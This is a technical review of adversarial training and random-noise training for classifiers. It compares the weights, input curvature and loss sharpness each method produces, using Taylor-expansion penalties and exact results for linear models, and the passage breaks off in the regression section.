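# Training on adversarial and on random input perturbations: effects on the learned weights and the curvature of the loss

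## The two kinds of training, and how perturbation size and sharpness are measured

Adversarial training and noise training both fit a machine-learning model to inputs that the trainer has deliberately altered slightly. Adversarial training uses the alteration within a fixed bound that most increases the model's current error, while noise training uses a random alteration that doesn't depend on the model. Both methods keep the original label, so a picture of a 3 with altered pixels is still labeled a 3. Both aim to produce a model whose answers stay the same when an input changes slightly.

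Researchers took up adversarial training after finding that image classifiers which do well on ordinary pictures fail on pictures with tiny, well-chosen changes. Even logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, has this weakness. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of them. When they moved every pixel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, choosing the more harmful direction for each, the error rose to 99%. Random changes of the same size do much less harm, mostly for geometric reasons.

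### The two objectives

A model has adjustable numbers, its weights, written together as $\theta$. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly the model with those weights does on input $x$ with correct label $y$. Ordinary training looks for the weights with the lowest average loss over the data. Noise training adds a random shift $\delta$ to each input and averages over the shifts as well:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\; \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim \nu}\big[L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\big].$$

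The trainer fixes the noise distribution $\nu$ in advance. Adversarial training replaces the inner average with a maximum, in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

Here $S$ is the set of allowed shifts. It is usually either the ball of shifts with Euclidean length at most $\varepsilon$ (an L2 bound) or the cube of shifts that change no coordinate by more than $\varepsilon$ (an L∞ bound).

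If the noise stays inside $S$, the adversarial loss at any given weights is at least as large as the noise loss, because an average cannot exceed a maximum. Goodfellow and colleagues made this point for uniform noise in the cube. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so the inequality need not hold for it.

Noise training is easy to carry out. Each time an example comes up, the trainer draws a fresh $\delta$ and takes an ordinary gradient step. Because $\nu$ does not depend on $\theta$, these steps follow the gradient of the noise objective on average. In adversarial training, the trainer must first search for a shift that makes the loss large, for every example at every step, and the worst shift changes as the weights change.

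Once the worst shift is found, Danskin's theorem justifies holding it fixed and taking a normal gradient step on the altered input. If there is a single worst shift, the gradient of the maximum loss with respect to the weights equals the gradient of the loss at that shift. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that real networks do not meet the theorem's conditions, because their loss has kinks and the search finds only approximate maxima. They rely instead on experiments in which the adversarial loss fell steadily during training. The theorem also covers only first derivatives, which is a problem for studying curvature because curvature depends on second derivatives.

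### Approximating the worst case

For a deep network nobody has a formula for the inner maximum. The cheapest approximation, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues, pretends that the loss is linear near $x$. Let $g = \nabla_x L$ be the gradient with respect to the input. A shift $\delta$ then changes the loss by about $g^\top \delta$, and if each coordinate may move by at most $\varepsilon$, the best choice is to move all of them by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction of the gradient's sign:

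$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g), \qquad g^\top\delta = \varepsilon \|g\|_1 .$$

The L1 norm $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Under an L2 bound, the best shift is $\varepsilon g/\|g\|_2$ and the rise is $\varepsilon\|g\|_2$. In both cases, the rise is $\varepsilon$ times the gradient's size in the *dual norm* of the norm that bounds the shift. The dual of L∞ is L1, and L2 is its own dual.

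Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of this kind, recomputing the gradient before each one. If a step leaves the allowed set, PGD moves the point back to the nearest point inside. Mądry and colleagues started each search from a random point in the cube. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they used 40 steps of 0.01 with $\varepsilon = 0.3$. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they used 7 steps of 2 with $\varepsilon = 8$ on a 0-to-255 pixel scale; most later work writes this bound as 8/255.

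The results of adversarial training depend heavily on how thoroughly it searches for damaging perturbations. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, a wide network trained on FGSM inputs correctly classified 95.1% of FGSM-perturbed test images, 90.3% of unaltered ones, and 0.0% of PGD-perturbed ones. It had fitted the narrow set of perturbations that one step produces. The same network trained on PGD inputs scored 87.3% on unaltered images and 45.8% against a 20-step PGD attack. FGSM training does not always fail, because at small $\varepsilon$ the loss is often close enough to linear that one step ends near where several would. A claim about "adversarial training" therefore needs to specify the attack and $\varepsilon$.

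To test whether PGD comes close to the true maximum of the loss, Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of a handful of images. They found many separate maxima with nearly equal loss, so gradient methods are unlikely to find a much worse perturbation, although they acknowledge that an isolated one could still exist.

In linear models the approximation problem disappears. For logistic regression with weights $w$ and labels $y = \pm 1$, FGSM finds the exact worst case, and the adversarial loss on one example has a closed form, which Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, write as

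$$\ln\!\big(1 + e^{-y\,w^\top x + \varepsilon\|w\|_1}\big).$$

The attack reduces the margin $y\,w^\top x$ (the label times the linear score) by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. Most exact results about adversarial training start from this expression or its L2 counterpart.

### Why "the same magnitude" is ambiguous

Suppose that an adversarial shift and a random shift have the same length $r$. The adversarial shift, if it points along the gradient $g$, changes a linear function by $r\|g\|_2$. The random shift changes it by $r\|g\|_2\cos\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the angle between shift and gradient. The squared cosines of a direction with $d$ perpendicular axes add up to 1, and for a uniformly random direction no axis is special, so $\cos^2\varphi$ averages $1/d$. The typical change is therefore

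$$\frac{r\,\|g\|_2}{\sqrt d},$$

smaller than the aligned change by a factor of $\sqrt d$. An MNIST image has $d = 784$ pixels and the factor is 28. A CIFAR-10 image has $d = 3072$ values and the factor is 55.

The random change is also as likely to lower the loss as to raise it. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded early on that zero-mean noise protects very inefficiently against adversarial examples, because much of it barely changes the loss and some of it makes the input easier.

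One can also ask how far an input must move before the classifier changes its answer. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) distinguished robustness to random noise from robustness to worst-case shifts, and *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) gave the general result. Let $r^*$ be the distance from the input to the nearest point with a different label. For a linear classifier in $d$ dimensions, the distance along a random direction is $r^*/|\cos\varphi|$, where $\varphi$ is the angle between that direction and the shortest path to the boundary. This is typically about $\sqrt d\, r^*$. The 2016 paper also considers an attacker who chooses the worst shift within a random subspace of $m$ dimensions, for whom the distance is about $\sqrt{d/m}\; r^*$. An attacker confined to a random 1% of the dimensions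 therefore needs a shift only about ten times longer than an unconfined one.

The theorem's bounds are loose for purely random noise ($m = 1$), so "$\sqrt d$" is only a rough summary of that case. The constants are close to 1 when $m$ is 250 or more. At $m = 1$, with the failure parameter at 0.05, the bounds on the distance are $0.3\sqrt d\,r^*$ and $33\sqrt d\,r^*$, and for two classes they are guaranteed to hold only with probability above 70%. Some of this width is unavoidable because a random direction can be almost parallel to the boundary.

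For nonlinear classifiers, the proof also requires the decision boundary, the surface on which the predicted class changes, to be nearly flat. The curvature of this surface is distinct from the curvature of the loss, discussed below. Fawzi and colleagues tested four network and dataset pairs on 1,000 images each and found that measured distances averaged 1.00 to 1.10 times the predicted ones. Their smallest subspace had $m = d/100$, or about 30 dimensions on CIFAR-10, so they did not test purely random perturbations.

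Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) closed that gap in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*. They measured the noise size at which 1.5% of random draws change the label. An estimate proportional to $\sqrt d$, with one constant fitted on a linear MNIST classifier, also predicted the noise tolerance of VGG-19, a large image network of the time. Both sets of measurements are now old and come from networks with ordinary training.

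Under an L∞ bound, the gap depends on the weights as well as the dimension. Franceschi and colleagues show that for uniform noise in a cube, the gap is a factor of order $\|w\|_1/\|w\|_2$. This ratio is about $0.8\sqrt d$ if the weights point in a random direction. If the classifier uses a single coordinate, the ratio is 1, and noise is about as dangerous as an attack with the same bound. Training that changes how weight is spread over the coordinates therefore also changes the gap.

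### Equal bounds, unequal lengths

Two perturbations within the same L∞ bound can have different L2 lengths. FGSM moves every coordinate by the full $\varepsilon$, to a corner of the cube that the bound allows, so its perturbation has L2 length $\varepsilon\sqrt d$, or about 1.74 for $\varepsilon = 8/255$ on CIFAR-10. Uniform noise in the cube has variance $\varepsilon^2/3$ in each coordinate, so its typical L2 length is $\varepsilon\sqrt{d/3}$, or about 1.00 in the same setting. The table also gives the typical change that each perturbation causes in a linear function whose gradient has length 1 and normally distributed entries.

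| Shift on CIFAR-10, from $\varepsilon = 8/255$ | L2 length | Typical change in the function |
|---|---|---|
| Along the gradient, same length as a corner | 1.74 | 1.74 |
| FGSM corner | 1.74 | 1.39 |
| Random corner ($+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ in each coordinate) | 1.74 | 0.031 |
| Uniform noise in the cube | 1.00 | 0.018 |

A comparison of adversarial and noise training can use perturbations with the same bound, the same length or the same effect on the loss. Uniform noise in the cube has the same bound as the adversarial perturbation but is shorter by a factor of $\sqrt 3$. Randomly chosen corners of the cube match both the bound and the length, and Goodfellow and colleagues used them as a control alongside uniform noise. Matching the effect is impractical for images because the uniform noise would have to be about 77 times larger, or 2.4 on a pixel scale that runs from 0 to 1.

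L2 bounds cause less trouble, because in high dimensions nearly all the volume of a ball lies close to its surface, so a point drawn uniformly from it has length close to $\varepsilon$. Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ per coordinate has length about $\sigma\sqrt d$. On CIFAR-10, $\sigma = 0.1$ gives a length of 5.5, about three times that of the FGSM corner at 8/255. Clipping to the valid pixel range also shortens perturbations, especially on MNIST, where most pixels are black and cannot go lower.

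### Curvature in the inputs and curvature in the weights

The Hessian of a function is the matrix of its second derivatives. It describes how the slope changes from place to place. The eigenvalue of each eigenvector is the curvature in that eigenvector's direction.

The loss depends on both the input and the weights, so it has two Hessians. This report uses *input curvature* for the curvature measured by $\nabla^2_x L$, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the input, and *sharpness* for the curvature measured by $\nabla^2_\theta L$, the corresponding matrix for the weights. FGSM approximates the loss as linear in the input, and input curvature indicates how accurate that approximation remains as an image changes. Sharpness measures how much the loss rises when the weights move away from a minimum.

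Logistic regression shows that they are separate quantities. Write the loss on one example as $\ell(m)$, where $m = y\,w^\top x$ is the margin. Then

$$\nabla^2_x L = \ell''(m)\, w w^\top, \qquad \nabla^2_w L = \ell''(m)\, x x^\top,$$

with largest eigenvalues $\ell''(m)\|w\|_2^2$ and $\ell''(m)\|x\|_2^2$. Take an example with margin 2 and halve the weights. The margin drops to 1 and $\ell''$ rises from 0.105 to 0.197. Sharpness nearly doubles, while input curvature falls by about half. A method can flatten the loss in one of these senses and sharpen it in the other.

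### Measures of sharpness, and the rescaling objection

To compare two models, researchers reduce the weight Hessian to a single number, which here is its largest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\max}$ by default. At a minimum of the loss, the worst small change to the weights of length $\rho$ raises the loss by about $\tfrac12\lambda_{\max}\rho^2$. Gradient descent on a quadratic loss also becomes unstable once $\lambda_{\max}$ exceeds 2 divided by the step size. The trace, which is the sum of all the eigenvalues, measures the effect of random changes to the weights. Adding independent random noise of variance $s^2$ to every weight raises the loss by $\tfrac12 s^2$ times the trace on average. A model with one very steep direction and thousands of flat ones has a large $\lambda_{\max}$ but may have a modest trace.

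*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) shows that both numbers can change even when the function the network computes does not. Many networks use the ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Multiplying its input by a positive number $\alpha$ multiplies its output by $\alpha$, so we can multiply the weights of one layer by $\alpha$ and divide those of the next by $\alpha$ without changing the network's function. This divides the first layer's block of the Hessian by $\alpha^2$ and multiplies the second layer's block by $\alpha^2$. The paper proves that such rescaling can turn any minimum with a non-zero Hessian into an equivalent network with an arbitrarily large $\lambda_{\max}$. Since the two networks make identical predictions, raw sharpness cannot by itself explain how well a network does on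 new data.

A toy case shows how much rescaling can change sharpness. Let a network of $K$ layers be the product $a_1 a_2\cdots a_K$ of its weights, with loss $(a_1 a_2\cdots a_K - 1)^2$. At any minimum, the sharpness is $\lambda_{\max} = 2\sum_k 1/a_k^2$. With two layers, the weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) have the same product, but the first pair gives a sharpness of 4 and the second about 200. Rescaling can lower sharpness only to $2K$, which it reaches when all the weights have equal size. *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024) uses the same product to explain why a lower bound on sharpness grows in proportion to depth, and proves that the sharpness of linear networks can grow without limit as one layer's weights shrink.

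Filter normalisation is the usual answer to the objection. *Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression* (Yamada, Kanai and colleagues, 2021) describes the method, which comes from Li and colleagues (2018). It takes a random direction $h$ in weight space and rescales the part of $h$ that belongs to each filter (a group of weights that produces one output channel) to have the same norm as the filter. The loss at $\theta + \alpha h$ is then plotted against $\alpha$. Because the steps are relative to the size of each filter, enlarging one layer and shrinking the next doesn't change the plot. In the toy case, each weight moves from $a_k$ to $a_k(1 \pm \alpha)$. The original weights multiply to 1 in both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), so the two give the same curves.

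Filter-normalised plots can also miss the one steep direction that determines $\lambda_{\max}$. By the same $\sqrt d$ argument as before, a random direction among millions of weights overlaps very little with any single eigenvector. The plot therefore shows something closer to an average curvature, as the trace does, so plots and $\lambda_{\max}$ can differ on which of two models is sharper even when both are computed correctly.

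### Which loss, and whether the adversarial inputs move

A reported sharpness also depends on which loss the researcher differentiates. However a model was trained, its weight Hessian can be computed for the loss on clean, noisy or adversarial inputs, and these Hessians can differ widely at the same weights. In logistic regression, an attack that cuts an example's margin from 3 to 1 raises the second derivative of the loss, $\ell''$, from 0.045 to 0.197. Ignoring the small change in the input, sharpness on that example more than quadruples with the weights unchanged. A model is also near a minimum only of the loss it was trained on. The gradients of the other losses may be far from zero, in which case the Hessian eigenvalue alone doesn't determine how much the loss rises when the weights are perturbed.

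The other choice arises only with adversarial inputs. When the weights move, the worst-case shift moves too. A researcher can ignore this, compute the adversarial inputs once, hold them still and differentiate twice with respect to the weights. The result is the *fixed-example Hessian*. Or the researcher can differentiate the worst-case loss itself, letting the inputs follow the weights, which gives the *full adversarial Hessian*. Write $\delta^*(\theta)$ for the worst shift at weights $\theta$. Where it is unique and varies smoothly,

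$$\nabla^2_\theta \max_\delta L \;=\; \underbrace{\nabla^2_{\theta\theta} L}_{\text{fixed-example}} \;+\; \nabla^2_{\theta\delta} L \;\frac{\partial \delta^*}{\partial \theta}.$$

Danskin's theorem removes the movement of $\delta^*$ from the first derivative of the worst-case loss but not from the second. The extra term in the second derivative can only add curvature, because the worst-case loss is at least as large as the fixed-example loss at every setting of the weights and equal to it at the current one. In linear models, whether this term is included can decide whether adversarial training appears to sharpen the loss at all, as the exact results on sharpness show.

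Feng and Paudice use the fixed-example Hessian, which they call standard practice, because differentiating through the attack would take too much computation. Sign-based attacks pose a second obstacle because the derivative of the sign function is zero wherever it exists. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that gradient descent on the FGSM loss therefore cannot account for how the attack changes with the weights. Differentiating through such an attack gives the fixed-example Hessian almost everywhere, and the attack's response to the weights appears only as jumps where a sign flips. Yamada and colleagues, by contrast, derive the full adversarial Hessian for L2 attacks on logistic regression, and for their loss plots they recompute the worst case at every shifted setting of the weights. Their sharpness figures are therefore not directly comparable with those of Feng and Paudice. Noise training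 avoids the problem because its perturbations do not depend on the weights, so its Hessian is the average of the Hessians over the noisy inputs.

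## Approximation theory: the penalty each kind of training adds to the loss

When the shifts are small, adversarial training and noise training both amount to ordinary training with a penalty added to the loss. A Taylor expansion gives the penalty. Write $g = \nabla_x L$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and $H = \nabla_x^2 L$ for the matrix of second derivatives, both taken at the clean input. Then

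$$L(x+\delta) = L(x) + g^\top\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta + \text{terms of third order and above}.$$

### The two expansions

Suppose first that $\delta$ is random, with mean zero, variance $\sigma^2$ in every coordinate and no correlation between coordinates. The term $g^\top\delta$ then averages to zero. The quadratic term is a sum of products $H_{ij}\delta_i\delta_j$. Products of two different coordinates average to zero as well, and each square $\delta_i^2$ averages $\sigma^2$, so only the diagonal of $H$ remains:

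$$\mathbb{E}\,L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\,H .$$

The trace sums the curvature over $d$ perpendicular directions. At this order, noise training penalises total input curvature but does not directly penalise the slope of the loss.

For an adversary with an L2 bound and small $\varepsilon$, the best shift is again $\varepsilon\hat g$, where $\hat g = g/\|g\|_2$. Keeping the second-order term as well gives

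$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \varepsilon\|g\|_2 + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\,\hat g^\top H\,\hat g .$$

The true worst shift also turns slightly towards directions of high curvature, but this changes the maximum loss only at order $\varepsilon^3$. For any other norm, the leading term is $\varepsilon\|g\|_*$, where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual norm. Under an L∞ bound, the second-order term is $\tfrac{\varepsilon^2}{2}s^\top H s$, where $s$ is the vector of signs of $g$.

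### Comparing the terms at matched size

Setting $\sigma = \varepsilon/\sqrt d$ gives the noise a typical length of $\varepsilon$. Its penalty becomes

$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Tr}\,H}{d},$$

which is $\varepsilon^2/2$ times the average eigenvalue of $H$. The adversary's leading term is of order $\varepsilon$ and the noise term is of order $\varepsilon^2/d$, provided that the trace doesn't itself grow with $d$. If the loss curved equally in every direction, the trace would be $d$ times a single eigenvalue and the $1/d$ would cancel. Image classifiers are usually far from that case. For a ReLU network with $c$ classes and the usual cross-entropy loss, at most $c-1$ eigenvalues of $H$ differ from zero, which on CIFAR-10 means 9 out of 3072.

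The table shows how much the two penalties differ in logistic regression, for an example with margin 2 in 3072 dimensions. The L2 attack cuts the margin by $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$. The last column gives the average rise in the loss under Gaussian noise with the same typical length as the attack.

| Cut in margin | True rise under attack | First-order estimate | With second-order term | Average rise under noise |
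|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0125 | 0.0119 | 0.0124 | 0.00000017 |
| 1 | 0.186 | 0.119 | 0.172 | 0.000017 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 0.00027 |

In the middle row, the attack raises the loss about 11,000 times as much as the noise does. Increasing $\sigma$ narrows the gap, because the noise penalty grows with $\sigma^2$, but the noise is then no longer the same size as the attack.

The noise penalty is also hard to detect during training. A single draw changes the loss by roughly $g^\top\delta$, which averages to zero but has a standard deviation of $\sigma\|g\|_2$. In the middle row that is 0.0022, about 126 times the penalty, so the standard deviation of the average falls to the size of the penalty only after about 16,000 draws. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, give this variance as one reason why training on random shifts is less stable than training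 on adversarial ones.

### Noise training as Tikhonov regularisation

A penalty on curvature sounds different in kind from a penalty on slope. For squared error, however, most of the curvature of the loss comes from the slope of the model's output. Let the model have one output $y(x)$ and let the loss be $\tfrac12(y-t)^2$ for a target $t$. Differentiating twice gives $H = \nabla y\,\nabla y^\top + (y-t)\,\nabla^2 y$, and the noise penalty is

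$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\Big[\,\|\nabla y\|_2^2 + (y-t)\,\mathrm{Tr}\,\nabla^2 y\,\Big].$$

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, drops the second term, which multiplies the residual $y-t$ by the second derivatives of the output. (His printed formula has an extra factor of ½ on this term, apparently by mistake, but this does not affect the argument.) The remaining term penalises the squared slope of the output. This is a form of Tikhonov regularisation, the classical technique of keeping a fitted function smooth by penalising its derivatives.

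Bishop wanted to remove the term because it makes the two-term penalty unsafe to minimise directly. The term can be negative without limit, since a network can bend sharply downwards wherever its output is above the target. He justified removing it on the grounds that it is only of order $\sigma^4$ at the solution. With squared error and no noise, the best output at $x$ is the average target for that $x$, and small noise moves the best output away from this average by an amount of order $\sigma^2$. The average residual is then of order $\sigma^2$, and the term multiplies it by another factor of $\sigma^2$. Individual residuals may still be large, as they are when the targets are noisy, so long as they cancel at each $x$.

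This reasoning assumes a very large data set and a model flexible enough to reach the average target. In a finite data set where each input occurs once, the average target at that input is its one label, so the model has to fit every training label closely for the dropped term to be small. Early in training, the residuals are large and the dropped term is too large to ignore.

A small residual also justifies less than Bishop claimed. It makes the dropped term small, but the term still affects where the minimum lies, because changing $y$ changes the residual too. For example, if inputs are spread evenly along a line and the true relation is $t = \sin x$, a flexible model trained with Gaussian noise learns $e^{-\sigma^2/2}\sin x$, whereas one trained with the squared-slope penalty learns $\sin x/(1+\sigma^2)$. At $\sigma = 0.3$ the amplitudes are 0.956 and 0.917. For small noise, the penalty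 flattens the curve twice as much as training with noise does. An (1996), in *The Effects of Adding Noise During Backpropagation Training on a Generalization Performance*, likewise concluded that the penalties from input noise are related to the standard regularisers but distinct from them.

For classification with a predicted probability $y$, Bishop's method gives the penalty $\|\nabla y\|_2^2$ divided by $y(1-y)$. If $y$ is the logistic function of a score $a$, this equals $y(1-y)\|\nabla a\|_2^2$. The penalty is again a squared slope, here the slope of the score, and its weight $y(1-y)$ is largest at $y = 1/2$.

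Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, extend the calculation to noise in every layer except the last. Let $J_k$ be the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to the activations of layer $k$, where layer 0 is the input, and let $M$ be the Hessian of the loss with respect to the outputs. Noise of variance $\sigma_k^2$ in layer $k$ adds

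$$\frac12\sum_k \sigma_k^2\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(J_k^\top M J_k\big)$$

plus a remainder containing higher derivatives. For squared error $M$ is the identity matrix. For cross-entropy it is $\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$, where $p$ is the vector of predicted class probabilities. The sum cannot be negative in either case, and with noise in the input alone only the $k=0$ term is left. Noise in every layer penalises the layers near the output most heavily, because the derivative of a late layer enters more of the $J_k$.

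Their evidence for ignoring the remainder is limited. They computed the explicit penalty and the remainder for 250 random initialisations of a six-layer network, at noise variances from 0.1 to 4, and the penalty was larger in every batch. It stayed larger over the first 100 training steps. However, a remainder smaller than the penalty can still be a large fraction of it, and 100 steps is very early in training. It is more persuasive that, on a data set of house-number photographs at variance 0.1, networks trained with the penalty instead of noise had similar test losses throughout training to those trained with noise.

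### Adversarial training as a gradient penalty

The corresponding result for adversarial training needs only the leading term. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) show in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that, for small $\varepsilon$, training on equal parts clean and attacked inputs amounts to adding $\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\|g\|_*$ to the loss. The factor of one half appears because only half the inputs are attacked, so training on attacked inputs alone, as Mądry and colleagues do, gives the full $\varepsilon\|g\|_*$. With an L2 bound, the penalty matches *double backpropagation*, a method that Drucker and LeCun proposed in 1991 to improve generalisation.

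The adversarial training penalty is linear in the size of the gradient, whereas Bishop's is quadratic in the slope of the output. As a slope shrinks, a quadratic penalty's push toward zero weakens, while a linear penalty's push stays constant.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the correspondence on CIFAR-10. They trained copies of one convolutional network with explicit gradient penalties, one-step adversarial inputs or PGD, over a range of strengths. After they rescaled $\varepsilon$ to account for the different norms, the methods gave nearly the same gradient sizes, vulnerability and trade-off between vulnerability and accuracy. L1 and L2 penalties were interchangeable because the two norms of the gradient stayed proportional across the trained networks. But the attacks used to measure vulnerability moved each pixel by at most 0.5% of its range (about 1.3/255), which is about a sixth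 of the usual bound for CIFAR-10.

They also found that, as training went on, gradient norms fell on the training images but rose on the test images. The penalty acts only at the training points, and a small gradient there does not guarantee a small gradient elsewhere.

### Large perturbations

The adversarial expansion is inaccurate in the bottom row of the table, where the attack cuts the margin by 4. The first-order term accounts for about a quarter of the true rise in the loss, and the first- and second-order terms together account for two thirds. The approximation can be much worse for deep networks. The FGSM-trained network that collapsed under PGD had learned to do well on the perturbations given by the linear approximation, while the loss remained high at other nearby points.

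Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft (2020), in *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks*, bring curvature into a guarantee. Let $f$ be the gap between the scores of the predicted class and its rival, and suppose that within distance $R$ of the input the Hessian of $f$ has norm at most $K$. Then no shift smaller than

$$\min\left\{R,\; \frac{f(x)}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_* + \tfrac{R}{2}K}\right\}$$

can change the prediction. Curvature counts in proportion to the radius, so a gradient penalty may be enough for small attacks and not for large ones. Their MNIST experiments fit this: penalising the Hessian as well as the gradient brought an advantage only against the larger perturbations.

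*Noise Injection* (Grandvalet, Canu and Boucheron, 1997) describes what the expansion for noise leaves out. Averaging the loss over Gaussian noise is equivalent to running the heat equation for a time proportional to $\sigma^2$, with the loss as the initial temperature. The trace penalty is the first-order term in that time. How large the noise can be before this approximation becomes inaccurate depends on how smooth the network is over the whole region the noise reaches, which derivatives at the clean input cannot determine.

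### ReLU networks

The scores of a ReLU network are piecewise linear in the input, so their second derivatives are zero except at the kinks where a unit switches on or off. One might conclude that noise adds no penalty. The loss still curves, because it is a curved function of the scores. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) gives the input Hessian of the cross-entropy loss away from the kinks, which in the notation above is

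$$H = J^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)J, \qquad J = J_0 .$$

This is the matrix in Camuto and colleagues' formula for input noise. *Beyond Folklore* (2019) notes that the expression is exact for ReLU networks, but for smooth networks it is an approximation that leaves out the curvature of the scores. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) proves that the matrix has no negative eigenvalues. It has at most $c-1$ non-zero eigenvalues because the matrix in the middle has rank at most $c-1$.

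The kinks still matter, even though they occupy no volume. The function $|x|$, which two ReLU units can compute, has a second derivative of zero everywhere except at $x=0$, so the trace formula predicts that noise has no effect. But for inputs within about $\sigma$ of the kink, noise raises the function's average value by an amount of order $\sigma$, and the share of inputs that close is also proportional to $\sigma$. If inputs are spread evenly with density $\rho$ around the kink, the rise averaged over all inputs is $\rho\sigma^2$, the same order as the penalty the formula is meant to capture. An input perturbation can cross many kinks in a large network, so the Hessian at the clean input may understate the curvature over a perturbation of realistic size.

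### Examples the model already fits

Once a model fits an example, the gradient of the loss there approaches zero, and so does the first-order term of the adversarial penalty. With squared error, the curvature $\nabla y\,\nabla y^\top$ remains, so the penalties must be compared at second order. Miyato and colleagues analyse this situation using a measure of how far a shift moves the model's predictions from its current ones, which has its minimum, with zero slope, when the shift is zero. The adversarial shift then adds $\tfrac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\lambda_{\max}(H)$, where $H$ is the Hessian of that measure and $\lambda_{\max}(H)$ is its curvature in the most curved direction. Random shifts of the same length add $\tfrac{\varepsilon^2}{2d}\mathrm{Tr}\,H$, which depends on the average curvature over all directions. The ratio of the adversarial penalty to the random one lies between 1, when all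 directions curve equally, and $d$, when only one direction curves.

Cross-entropy differs because its gradient and curvature shrink together. In logistic regression, if $q$ is the probability that the model gives to the wrong class, the gradient has length $q\|w\|_2$ and the only non-zero curvature is $q(1-q)\|w\|_2^2$. As $q$ goes to zero, both penalties shrink in proportion to $q$, so the ratio of the adversarial penalty to the random one remains of order $d/\varepsilon$.

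A small penalty on a well-fitted example can understate the effect of an attack. When the margin $m$ is large, the logistic loss is close to $e^{-m}$, so an attack that cuts the margin by 4 multiplies the loss by about 55. The first-order expansion predicts a factor of 5, and the second-order expansion 13. A model can therefore have tiny gradients on its whole training set and still do badly under an attack of moderate size. This is a reason to search for the worst perturbation even where a gradient penalty would take less compute.

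### Low input curvature is not low sharpness

The derivatives in these penalties are all with respect to inputs or activations. Some papers nevertheless connect the penalties to *flat minima*, where the loss changes little when the weights change.

Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026), in *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, train on clean images for several epochs (passes through the data), then on noisy ones for an epoch, and repeat. For Gaussian noise they derive the trace penalty above. They also analyse impulse noise, which turns randomly chosen pixels black or white. Its mean is not zero, since on average it pulls every pixel towards mid-grey, so a first-order term survives:

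$$\tau\,\big(\tfrac12 - x\big)^\top g,$$

where $\tau$ is the share of pixels replaced. They call this Jacobian regularisation. But the term is the change in loss when the image loses contrast, and it can be negative. They bound it by a multiple of the gradient's norm, and lowering a quantity does not have to lower its upper bound. The expansion is doubtful in any case at their highest noise level, where $\tau = 0.65$ and nearly two thirds of the pixels are replacements.

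Wiemann and colleagues state that they minimise sharpness with respect to the inputs. They then suggest that this should lead to flatter solutions that generalise better, citing Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's 1997 work on flat minima, which concerns the weights. The derivation does not support this step from inputs to weights. The layer rescaling of Dinh and colleagues can raise sharpness with respect to the weights without limit, while leaving the input gradient, the input Hessian and the average loss under input noise unchanged. A penalty that depends only on the function therefore cannot rule out sharp weights. Training might still favour flat weights for some other reason, but showing that requires measuring the weight Hessian.

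Camuto and colleagues make a similar claim, that noise leads training to wider minima, and they do plot the trace of the weight Hessian during training, for a network with two layers of 32 units. Their noise also enters the hidden layers, so the result is only weak evidence about noise in the inputs alone. In 1996, An had already distinguished noise in the inputs, which encourages an output that varies smoothly with the inputs, from noise in the weights, which encourages one that varies smoothly with the weights.

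## Exact results in linear models: the weights learned

A linear model gives an input $x$ the score $w^\top x$. For this model, we can write both training objectives exactly for perturbations of any size and compare the weights that minimise them.

### Regression: two penalties on the weights

Let $r = y - w^\top x$ be the residual on one example. A shift $\delta$ changes it by $-w^\top\delta$. An adversary with bound $\varepsilon$ can make that change any number between $-\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ and $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$, where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual norm, and the most harmful choice pushes the residual further from zero:

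$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\,(r - w^\top\delta)^2 = \big(|r| + \varepsilon\|w\|_*\big)^2 = r^2 + 2\varepsilon|r|\,\|w\|_* + \varepsilon^2\|w\|_*^2 .$$

Random shifts with mean zero, variance $\sigma^2$ in each coordinate and no correlation between coordinates give

$$\mathbb{E}\,(r - w^\top\delta)^2 = r^2 + \sigma^2\|w\|_2^2 .$$

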